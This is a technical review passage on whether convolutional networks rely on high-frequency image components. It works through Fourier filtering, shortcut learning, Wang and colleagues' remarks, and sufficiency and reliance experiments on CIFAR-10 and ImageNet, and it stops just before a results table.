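# High-frequency image components and shortcut learning in convolutional networks: the evidence for and against

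## Image frequencies, filtering and shortcut learning

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. CNNs classify photographs accurately, but not always by the features a person would name. One long-running hypothesis is that they use fine detail. Rapid changes from one pixel to the next make up an image's high-frequency components, while broad areas of light and dark make up its low-frequency components. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued that CNNs exploit high-frequency components that people can barely see, and that this helps explain both why the networks do well on new images and why tiny alterations can fool them. Other researchers have described part of this behaviour as shortcut learning, which means reaching the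 right answer by a method that fails when conditions change.

A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Its first layer slides many small filters over the grid, an operation called convolution. Each filter is a patch of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the filter responds strongly wherever the image resembles its pattern. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each response (a common one sets negative values to zero), pooling steps condense the responses over neighbouring positions, and a final linear layer produces one score per class. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, analyse about the smallest such network: one convolution layer, one nonlinearity, an average over the whole image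 and one linear layer. Practical networks repeat the convolution many times, with each layer working on the output of the one before. Training sets the filters by starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step to reduce the errors on the training images. Nothing in that procedure specifies which features the network should use.

Most experiments on image frequency use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes, and networks typically take its images at 224 by 224 pixels.

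### An image as a sum of waves

Imagine a square of grey stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and back again. The stripes run in some direction, they have a contrast, and they start at some position. The number of light-dark cycles that fit across the square is their spatial frequency, in cycles per image. Any digital image is a sum of such striped patterns, and the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is the calculation that finds them. For an image $x$ of $M$ by $N$ pixels, the online image-processing text *Fourier transform* gives a formula equivalent to

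$$F(u,v)=\sum_{a,b} x(a,b)\,\big(\cos\theta-j\sin\theta\big),\qquad \theta=2\pi\left(\frac{ua}{M}+\frac{vb}{N}\right)$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1, the sum runs over every pixel position $(a,b)$, and $u$ and $v$ count the cycles along the two axes. Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude of the wave, which sets the contrast of the stripes, and its angle $\varphi$ is the phase, which sets where the stripes fall. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ mirror each other and together make one ordinary wave:

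$$\frac{2\,|F(u,v)|}{MN}\cos\big(\theta+\varphi(u,v)\big)$$

The coefficient at $(0,0)$ corresponds to a pattern with no stripes and records only the average brightness. The inverse transform adds the patterns back together and returns the original image exactly. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the transform as a change of basis, which turns 1,024 pixel values into 1,024 coefficients. *Fourier transform* uses a photograph of a squirrel as its example. The smooth grey background needs mainly low frequencies, while the tail, where hair and background alternate quickly, needs high ones.

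Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, recall a well-known demonstration in which experimenters combine the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. The result looks like the photograph that supplied the phases. In the example given in *Phase information in the recognition of natural images* (2002), people usually see a tank when its phases are combined with the amplitudes of a flower. Natural photographs have similar amplitudes, so they differ from each other mainly in phase. An edge exists only where waves of many frequencies line up, so an outline is not confined to any single frequency band. Removing the high frequencies blurs the outline, and removing the low ones leaves a thin contour.

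Convolving an image with a filter, as the first layer of a CNN does, is equivalent to multiplying their Fourier transforms, provided the image wraps around at its borders. Every filter in that layer therefore strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, whatever else it may appear to detect.

### Splitting an image at a radius

To find out which frequencies matter to a network, researchers take some of them away. Wang and colleagues use a circular mask. They compute $z=\mathcal{F}(x)$ for an image $x$, arrange the coefficients with zero frequency at the centre $(c_i,c_j)$, and choose a cutoff radius $r$:

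$$z_l(i,j)=\begin{cases}z(i,j) & \text{if } d\big((i,j),(c_i,c_j)\big)\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad z_h=z-z_l$$

Here $d$ is Euclidean distance. The inverse transforms of the two parts are two images, the low-frequency component (LFC) $x_l=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_l)$ and the high-frequency component (HFC) $x_h=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_h)$, with $x=x_l+x_h$. For colour images, the procedure treats each channel separately. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, write the same split as multiplication by a mask of ones and zeros.

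In a 32 by 32 image, the highest frequency along an axis is 16 cycles, because one cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel. Both papers use cutoffs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10, which divide the 1,024 coefficients as follows.

| Cutoff $r$ | Coefficients in the LFC | Share of all coefficients | Width of one cycle at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 5% | 8 pixels |
| 8 | 197 | 19% | 4 pixels |
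| 12 | 441 | 43% | 2.7 pixels |
| 16 | 795 | 78% | 2 pixels |

In the last row, 22 percent of the frequencies remain even though 16 is the top of the axis, because the circular mask does not cover the corners of the square spectrum. These frequencies lie at distances of up to 22.6 from the center and are all slanting waves, so an HFC at $r=16$ contains no purely horizontal or vertical stripes.

The low-frequency component (LFC) always contains the image's average brightness, so the high-frequency component $x_h$ averages zero and has negative pixel values. Wang and colleagues rescaled the images to the normal pixel range before training networks on one component alone. Filtering with a hard-edged mask also adds faint ripples beside sharp contours, so a network's errors on filtered images may be partly due to the ripples rather than the missing frequencies.

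A frequency cutoff means little without the image size. Twelve cycles per image is three quarters of the maximum frequency along each axis of a 32-pixel image, but only about a tenth of the 112-cycle maximum for a 224-pixel image. In the larger image, one cycle at that frequency spans almost 19 pixels, and a mask with $r=12$ keeps less than 1 percent of the coefficients. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels to 32 removes nearly all of its high-frequency content. The "fine detail" of a CIFAR-10 picture is structure about a twelfth of the picture wide, which anybody can see in a larger photograph of the same scene. Results from small images therefore do not apply to large ones at the same $r$, and whether people can perceive a frequency band depends on the size at which they view the image.

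### Where the energy lies

In natural photographs, amplitude falls roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency. Power is the square of amplitude, so it falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A typical wave of 12 cycles therefore has about a twelfth of the amplitude of a one-cycle wave and 1/144 of its power. In *Image generation with shortest path diffusion*, Das, Fotiadis and colleagues (2023) measured the exponent for power as 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, both close to the textbook value of 2.

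There are more high frequencies than low ones, which partly makes up for their lower power. The number of coefficients at a distance $f$ from the centre grows in proportion to $f$ while their power shrinks as $1/f^2$, so each doubling of frequency holds about the same total energy. The band from 2 to 4 cycles has about as much energy as the band from 8 to 16, though the second contains about sixteen times as many coefficients. This equal split is one expression of the scale invariance that *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* associates with the power law, meaning that similar structure appears as one zooms in or out. In a 32-pixel image with an exact $1/f^2$ spectrum, excluding average brightness, the disc inside $r=4$ has 5 percent of the coefficients and about 54 percent of the energy. The region beyond $r=12$ has 57 percent of the coefficients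 but only about 12 percent of the energy, which is why an HFC looks like faint grey noise unless its contrast is increased.

The law describes an average over many pictures, and individual scenes vary widely around it. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* reports amplitude exponents between −0.20 and −1.74 for scenes as registered by melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the eye; a perfect $1/f$ scene would have an exponent of −1. The energy of an image component also doesn't determine how much information it carries about the class. A faint pattern that appears in every photograph of a frog and in no others would identify frogs perfectly, while a strong gradient of light from top to bottom may not help identify any class.

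### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. They illustrate it with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would give the same answers on new images made the same way. When the experimenters moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

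New images produced in the same way as the training data are in-distribution (ID) test data, while images that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) tests networks trained on ImageNet. It counts a second set of photographs collected by the same protocol as ID, and its OOD tests include sketches, cartoons and paintings. An OOD test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the changed images. If the experimenters had recoloured the stars without moving them, the location rule would still have worked.

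In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a correlation in the data is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut appears when a trained model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time on water), while others come from the way people gathered the data.

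Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, has a well-known case of the second kind. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text near the edge that names where the picture came from. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed which pixels contributed most to the decisions of two classifiers. One was a Fisher-vector model, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches, and on the tagged pictures it relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out weakened its verdict of "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier was a deep neural network, and it looked at the horse and rider; removing the tag made almost no difference to it. Both models had learned from the same photographs, so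 the spurious correlation was there for both, and one of them took the shortcut. (The deep network had a different one. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the borders of the image.)

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the idea into symbols. Split an input into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the quantity to predict. Then

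$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in training},\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in deployment.}$$

During training, the spurious part carries information about $y$ that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the particular deployment, so no property of the feature alone, including its spatial frequency, makes it spurious.

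Researchers do not agree on what counts as a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three definitions in use: a feature that works on in-distribution data but fails under a distribution shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that small deliberate perturbations can easily disrupt. The choice of definition affects whether a network's use of high frequencies counts as a shortcut. Under the third definition, a network that uses faint detail is taking a shortcut if an attacker can easily overwrite that detail, even if the network stays accurate on ordinary photographs. The first definition requires finding a distribution shift that lowers the network's accuracy.

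In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues listed high-frequency patterns as shortcut features, along with backgrounds and texture, the surface pattern that many CNNs favour over shape. High-frequency patterns are harder to catch than a source tag. A curator can spot the text in the horse pictures and crop it out, but can't tell by looking at photographs which of their thousands of Fourier coefficients happen to correlate with a label.

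### The frequency of an image and the frequency of a function

"High frequency" has a second meaning in research on neural networks. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, from response frequency, which measures how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. A network that takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits computes a function of 784 variables, and that function has high frequencies if a small change in the brightness of some pixel can change the output a lot. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions first, concerns only response frequency. In the paper's simplest illustration, which involves no images, a network trained on $\sin(x)+\sin(2x)$ learns $\sin(x)$ before $\sin(2x)$.

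A function can depend on high image frequencies and have a low response frequency, or the reverse. A score that adds up the brightness of every even column of pixels and subtracts that of every odd column responds only to the finest vertical stripes an image can hold. Yet the score is linear in the pixel values, so it varies about as slowly as a function can. A rule that depends only on average brightness, but switches its answer a hundred times as brightness goes from black to white, uses the lowest image frequency and has a very high response frequency.

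Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They make it easy to confuse the frequencies of the function a network learns with the frequencies of an image, because researchers have used both to explain them. Xu and colleagues mention that adversarial examples may be expected when the function has strong high frequencies. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers can produce them by disturbing the image's high-frequency component. Either explanation could be right without the other. Because the two kinds of frequency are different, the finding that networks learn slowly varying functions first does not by itself predict that they will prefer an image's coarse layout to its fine detail.

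## The argument that CNNs exploit high-frequency components

The argument began as an attempt to reconcile two facts about CNNs. They classify new images well even when they have far more adjustable weights than the training data would seem to justify, yet adversarial examples easily fool them. Abello (2021), in *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, still counted these among the most intriguing questions in the field. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had suggested an explanation for both. Training and test photographs share many superficial statistical cues, so a network could do well on both sets using those cues, without learning anything like the concept of a frog. A small perturbation that destroyed the cues would then make the network misclassify the image. Wang and colleagues later proposed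 that such cues lie in the image's high-frequency component.

No single paper sets out the whole argument that grew from this. Pieced together, it has five premises.

1. Within a dataset, high frequencies carry information about the label, and that information holds for new images from the same source.
2. Trained CNNs use this information.
3. People do not.
4. Something in CNNs, or in the way people train them, favours high frequencies.
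5. The use of high frequencies explains why adversarial examples work and why CNNs fail when conditions change.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A frequency band can carry information that no network uses, and a network can use a band without preferring it to others or being harmed by it. Citations tend to blur these distinctions. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of why AI-generated pictures make poor training data, treats the bias of CNNs towards high-frequency information as a known fact. Yet Haohan Wang, first author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, explicitly declined to assert premise 4, writing in a September 2020 blog post that the team was not claiming that networks tend towards high frequencies. Their claim was that nothing makes an ordinary network learn the low frequencies alone, so it may learn a mixture. Wang also left open whether this is good or bad, and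 called the high-frequency signal only one of the causes of adversarial vulnerability.

### Training on one spectrum, testing on another

Jo and Bengio needed versions of a dataset that a person would label identically but that differed in their Fourier statistics. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels. For the low-pass version, they kept only the frequencies inside a circle, with a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN. For the other version, they deleted each Fourier coefficient with a probability of 0.1, regardless of its frequency. They generated this random mask once, with different deletions for each colour channel, and applied it to every image. They presented sample images as evidence that the objects stayed recognisable, but did not test human observers.

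They then trained each ResNet (a deep CNN in which some connections skip layers) on one version and tested it on all of them. The 200-layer ResNet had the following error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent. The gap is the difference between the best and worst results in each row.

| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Randomly filtered test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
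| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |

The largest gap, the 28 percent in the paper's abstract, comes from a network trained on randomly filtered images and tested on low-pass ones, so it does not measure how much an ordinary CNN depends on high frequencies. The 18-point gap in the top row is a closer measure because it comes from a reliance test, in which a network is trained on whole photographs and then tested on images with a band removed. Here, the test images lost everything beyond 11 cycles.

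On SVHN, the same test lowered accuracy by only 6.4 points, even though the mask is far harsher. Its radius of 4.25 keeps 61 of the 1,024 coefficients, yet a CNN trained on the full spectrum still classified about 92 percent of the house-number digits correctly.

The random filter removes a tenth of the components in every frequency band, so errors on randomly filtered images are not evidence about high frequencies in particular. When it happens to remove a very low frequency from one colour channel, it tints the whole image. The network trained on low-pass images did badly on the randomly filtered ones, misclassifying 17 percent of them, but it handled unfiltered photographs well, even though those also contained fine detail that was absent from its training images. Its errors on the randomly filtered images therefore seem to have come from the gaps in the spectrum and the patterns they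 leave in the image, not from the added detail.

The two filters can be roughly compared by the energy they remove. In an image whose power falls as $1/f^2$, the random mask removes 10 percent of the energy on average, and the low-pass mask at radius 11 removes about 15 percent. For the network trained on whole photographs, the random mask added 6 points of error and the low-pass mask added 18. Removing an entire band of fine detail raised error much more than removing a similar amount of energy from across the spectrum. This fits premise 2, but only loosely, because the random mask leaves nine tenths of each band in place and the remaining waves may make up for the missing ones.

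Jo and Bengio concluded that CNNs rely on the Fourier statistics of their training set, but they did not single out the high frequencies. Depth made little difference: the gap was 20.2 points for a 92-layer network trained on whole photographs and 18.2 for the 200-layer network. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the networks any concepts. They compared it to adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set but does not guarantee protection against other kinds of attack. Another possible explanation is that a network misclassifies blurred images mostly because it has never seen any.

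The low-pass row is evidence against the view that fine detail accounts for the accuracy of CNNs. A network trained without frequencies above 11 cycles had an error rate of 6.35 percent on unfiltered photographs, compared with 5.22 percent for one trained on all frequencies. Including the high frequencies in training therefore lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Remark 1 and the selected examples

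Wang and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2020, start from the fact that people supply the labels. Write $f(x;\mathcal H)$ for the label a person gives to image $x$, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the answer of a network with weights $\theta$. The paper's assumption A1 is that only $x_l$, the low-frequency component, "is perceivable to human", whereas a CNN can use both $x_l$ and the high-frequency component $x_h$. The label is then

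$$y=f(x;\mathcal H)=f(x_l;\mathcal H),$$

and training looks for the weights that minimise a loss $\ell$, a measure of error:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell\big(f(\{x_l,x_h\};\theta),\,y\big).$$

Nothing in this objective discourages the use of $x_h$. Wang and colleagues conclude in Remark 1 that a CNN "may learn to exploit" the high-frequency component, and that its behaviour will then look strange to a person. They distinguish this from overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of individual training images. The high-frequency patterns they mean also occur in the test set, so using them raises test accuracy.

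Remark 1 is a statement about what can happen, and as such it is hard to dispute. But A1, taken literally, also limits how much the high frequencies can contribute. If the label depends on $x_l$ alone, then anyone who knows $x_l$ completely learns nothing more about the label from $x_h$. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(y;\,x_h\mid x_l)=0.$$

If a network extracted all the relevant information from an image's low-frequency component, the high-frequency component would add nothing useful. Every real network extracts that information imperfectly, so high-frequency detail can still help by providing a second cue or an easier one. On this account, though, the detail substitutes for information already present in the low-frequency component rather than supplying information that only the network can access.

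To show that the possibility is real, Wang and colleagues present eight CIFAR-10 test images. They split each image at $r=12$ into low- and high-frequency components and gave these to ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN trained on whole images. For each image, the network correctly classified the original and the high-frequency component, which looks like almost nothing to a person, but misclassified the low-frequency component, which looks nearly the same as the original. The first version of their paper, in 2019, showed the same pattern in other networks with three handwritten digits and three photographs.

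These examples are striking, but the authors selected them. According to Haohan Wang's blog post, the pattern appears in only about 600 images. If those come from the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, they make up 6 percent of it, and some would fit the pattern by chance. Jo and Bengio's network misclassified 23 percent of the test images after a similar low-pass filter. If ResNet-18 did so at about the same rate and guessed blindly on the high-frequency images, it would guess right one time in ten, and about 230 images would fit the pattern by chance. The true chance level depends on the error rate of Wang's own network and could be higher or lower. An excess over it would still be evidence for premise 2 in a small share of images, but would be little evidence about the other 94 percent.

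Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency component might be only noise. They split images with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes an image's matrix of pixel values as a sum of layers, ordered by strength, each a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern. Dropping the weak layers is a common way to remove noise. When the researchers substituted the strong layers for the low-frequency component and the weak layers for the high-frequency one, the weak part led to the correct prediction in far fewer images than the high-frequency component had. They inferred that CNNs exploit something more than random noise.

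This is a sensible check, but they report neither the number of images nor how many layers they counted as weak. If their weak layers together held less energy than the high-frequency component, they would find fewer such images regardless of what the signal was. Training networks on high frequencies alone tests premise 1 more directly. When Wang and colleagues did this at $r=12$, the networks did no better than chance on whole test images.

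### The corollary on accuracy and robustness

From Remark 1, Wang and colleagues go on to a formal claim that a CNN's use of high frequencies creates a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Let $\alpha$ be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The robustness of a network is then

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\alpha\big(f(x';\theta),y\big),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between images and the budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make. A network scores on an image only if it gives the right label for every altered version within the budget. Assumption A2 is that the network $\theta$ gives different answers to $x$ and $x_l$ for at least one sample:

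$$f(x;\theta)\neq f(x_l;\theta).$$

Corollary 1 states that, given A1 and A2, there is a sample that the network cannot classify both accurately and robustly, under any distance $d$, as long as $\epsilon\ge d(x,x_l)$. Wang and colleagues omit the proof, which takes only a few lines, because they consider it a direct outcome of the preceding discussion.

*Proof.* Take the sample that A2 provides. The network's answers to $x$ and $x_l$ differ, so at most one of them equals $y$. If $f(x;\theta)\ne y$, the network is not accurate on this sample. If $f(x;\theta)=y$, then $f(x_l;\theta)\ne y$. Since $d(x,x_l)\le\epsilon$, the image $x_l$ is among the versions $x'$ over which the minimum runs, so the minimum is 0 and the network is not robust on this sample. ∎

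The corollary is correct, but it gives the argument very little support. The proof never uses A1, which matters only for interpretation because it guarantees that a person would still give $x_l$ the label $y$. The proof also doesn't use anything about frequency, so it would still hold if $x_l$ were replaced with a rotated or recoloured copy of the image and A2 were changed to match. The conclusion also concerns a single sample, and any network with imperfect accuracy fails on many samples.

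The corollary also does not really show a trade-off, which would mean that making a network more accurate makes it less robust, because the proof does not compare networks. The original image always lies within the attacker's budget, so a network that is robust on a sample is also accurate on it. The corollary therefore amounts to the claim that the network is not robust on some image.

Then there is the size of the budget. Parseval's theorem states that the energy of an image is the same whether one adds it up over pixels or over Fourier coefficients, apart from a constant factor. For one colour channel of $M$ by $N$ pixels, this gives

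$$\|x-x_l\|_2^2=\|x_h\|_2^2=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{d((u,v),(0,0))>r}|F(u,v)|^2 .$$

The distance from $x$ to $x_l$ is thus the square root of the energy in the high-frequency component. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the pixel values and $s$ the share of the energy, excluding average brightness, that lies beyond $r$. The root-mean-square change per pixel is then $\sigma\sqrt{s}$. In a $32\times32$ image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, $s$ is about 0.12 at $r=12$. With $\sigma=0.2$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a moderate contrast, this change is about 0.07, or 18 grey levels out of 255.

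In their adversarial attack experiments, Wang and colleagues limit the change to any single pixel value. They train one network against attacks with a limit of 8 grey levels, or 0.03, which they call the popular choice, and test with limits of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. Under this kind of limit, $d(x,x_l)$ is the largest change that removing the high frequencies makes to any pixel value. It can't be smaller than the root-mean-square change, and is usually several times larger because high-frequency energy gathers at edges. In a typical image, the root-mean-square change alone exceeds 0.06, so the image fails the condition $\epsilon\ge d(x,x_l)$ at 0.03 and 0.06, and the larger changes at edges almost certainly make it fail at 0.09 too. Even if the changes were spread evenly, an image with $\sigma=0.2$ would need less than about 2 percent of its energy beyond $r=12$ to meet the condition at 0.03.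 For most photographs, then, the corollary does not apply to the small perturbations that made adversarial examples famous. High frequencies may still help to explain those perturbations, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Whether people can see the high-frequency component

Assumption A1 is a claim about human eyesight. Vision scientists measure the relevant quantities by showing people striped patterns and finding the lowest contrast at which the stripes are visible. The reciprocal of that threshold, plotted against spatial frequency, is the contrast sensitivity function. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, describe it as the boundary between visible and invisible striped patterns. Spatial frequency is measured here in cycles per degree of visual angle, so a pattern's frequency depends on how large the image appears to the viewer. According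 to *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, sensitivity peaks near 4 cycles per degree on average, with individual peaks between 2 and 6.

Viewing conditions determine how a cutoff in cycles per image converts to cycles per degree. A 32-pixel picture that is 8 millimetres wide on a screen 60 centimetres away spans about three quarters of a degree. Everything beyond $r=12$ then lies between roughly 16 and 30 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is far below its peak. If the same picture is enlarged to span 3 degrees, the band runs from 4 to 7.5 cycles per degree, starting at the average peak. So whether A1 holds for a CIFAR-10 image depends on how large the image is displayed.

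The blog post describes the high-frequency reconstructions as mostly black to the human eye. They look that way because a screen cannot display their negative pixel values unless someone first adds a mid-grey background. With the grey added and the contrast raised, a high-frequency component can show recognisable outlines.

People can also classify objects from such images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed filtered ImageNet photographs to five or six observers for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Three CNNs trained on ordinary photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) classified images with the same distortions. People were clearly more accurate than the networks on low-pass images, as expected under A1, but they were also clearly more accurate on high-pass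 images. If high frequencies were visible to CNNs and invisible to people, the networks should have done better on the high-pass images. The filters had soft edges and the photographs were larger than those in CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't test A1 at $r=12$, but it does rule out A1 as a general truth about human vision.

Remark 1 could rest on the weaker assumption that people give an image the same label with and without its high frequencies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even this fails for some images. In a further experiment, they used a network that finds and names objects in photographs of everyday scenes. Its mean average precision, a standard score for this task, fell from 35.6 to 27.5 percent when they removed the frequencies beyond $r=128$. They remark that fine detail may be important for small objects, and that some objects in the blurred images may be unclear to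 people too. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, the network detected some objects better after the blurring, for no reason apparent to a human observer.

Premise 3 has some support if it means that people rely less on fine detail, not that they can't see it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of image classifiers with those of people who saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds at a size of 3 degrees. Their measure, error consistency, is 1 if a model and a person fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Their main model, a large classifier that is not a CNN, scored 0.28. When they blurred the model's test images but kept the same human data, the score rose to 0.37, and most of the other models they tried also became more human-like. The best blur roughly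 matched the human contrast sensitivity function for such short exposures. Part of the gain may have come from bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's, since error consistency can be high only if the two are about equally accurate.

The blur that worked best, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, was also mild by the standards of CIFAR-10. In a 224-pixel image, it halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles per image and leaves about 70 percent of the amplitude at 12 cycles. CIFAR-10 images contain nothing above 16 cycles along each axis, so the detail that people seem to neglect in a brief glimpse is mostly too fine to appear in them. Much of what Wang and colleagues removed at $r=12$ falls within the range of frequencies that people use when the picture is large enough.

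## What high frequencies reveal about the class and how far trained networks depend on them

Premises 1 and 2 require different experiments. To find out whether high frequencies carry information about the class, researchers run sufficiency tests, in which they train a network on one frequency band and usually test it on the same band. To find out whether ordinary networks depend on high frequencies, they run reliance tests like Jo and Bengio's.

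### Training on one band

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs, using square masks instead of circular ones. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, yet a network classified more than 30 percent of new ones correctly. With only high frequencies left, they looked almost blank until the researchers stretched their contrast, but accuracy still reached 50 percent. The network for unfiltered photographs scored 76 percent, and guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1 percent. Fine detail therefore carries a lot of information about the class, and this information also holds for new photographs, as premise 1 requires.

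The 30 and 50 percent figures each depend on how much the mask removed, so they cannot be used to rank the two bands. Accuracy fell much faster when Yin and colleagues removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

The appendix of *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* gives results for milder filters on CIFAR-10, where the unfiltered network scored 96.3 percent. A network behind a low-pass filter 15 coefficients wide scored 92.4 percent. That filter keeps 225 of the 1,024 coefficients, up to 7 cycles along each axis, so the remaining four fifths of the spectrum added about four points. A network behind a high-pass filter 31 coefficients wide scored 93.8 percent. The paper defines this filter so that it removes only the 63 coefficients with zero cycles along one axis or the other. The score is not strong evidence that fine detail reveals the class, because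 even a wave that makes a single cycle in each direction passes through the filter.

Wang and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency components of the images, then measured its accuracy on the original images.

| Cutoff $r$ | Trained on LFC: training images | Trained on LFC: whole test images | Trained on HFC: training images | Trained on HFC: whole test images |
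|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7 | 61.7 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 97.9 | 71.5 | 97.7 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 97.9 | 75.2 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 93.8 | 12.8 |

They concluded that low frequencies are much more generalizable than high ones. That may be right, but most of this table can't establish it, because the input changes between training and testing, and it changes much more for the networks trained on high frequencies. In a typical image at $r=12$, the low-frequency component holds about 88 percent of the energy. A network trained on that component is therefore tested on slightly sharper images, while a network trained on the other 12 percent is tested on images with about seven times as much unfamiliar energy as familiar energy. The rescaling increases this mismatch, because it raised the contrast of the fine detail during training, and the whole test images show that detail at its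 natural, faint level.

The comparison is fairest at $r=4$, where the two components have roughly equal energy. The low-frequency network is still more accurate, at 62 percent against 20 percent for the high-frequency network. Absolute accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network, trained at a similar cutoff of 11, classified nearly 94 percent of whole images correctly.

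Lin and colleagues built a training set that avoids much of the mismatch. They combined the high frequencies of each CIFAR-10 image with the low frequencies of an image from another class, and kept the label that belonged to the high frequencies. The low frequencies were useless for predicting the label, so the network had to learn from the rest. It scored 76 percent on the high-frequency components of new images at $r=8$ and 64 percent at $r=12$, where an ordinary network scored 16 percent. Detail beyond 12 cycles can therefore identify the class of a CIFAR-10 image at least 64 percent of the time. The chance-level result in the table above reflects how the networks were trained and tested, not a lack of information. Beyond $r=16$, in the corners of the spectrum, accuracy fell to 11 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

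*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also replaces the band removed by filtering with the same band from randomly chosen training images. Networks reached high training accuracy from either band, but those that learned from high frequencies did poorly on validation images, and worse than those that learned from low frequencies. So premise 1 holds, though high frequencies are a less dependable signal of the class than low frequencies. The class information in the two bands also overlaps heavily, since either band alone is enough to classify many images.

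### What an ordinary network loses

A network trained on whole images may use only part of the class information in them. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then kept only the frequencies up to $r=5$ in the test images, which left 81 coefficients. Accuracy fell from 94.9 percent to 18.6 percent. A second network, trained with a penalty on sensitivity to anything above the lowest frequencies, scored 78.3 percent on the same filtered images, so the remaining coefficients held class information that the ordinary network could hardly use without the higher frequencies.

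Lin and colleagues found the same dependence by filtering images from both ends of the spectrum. Their ResNet-50 scored 95.4 percent on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images and the following on filtered ones.

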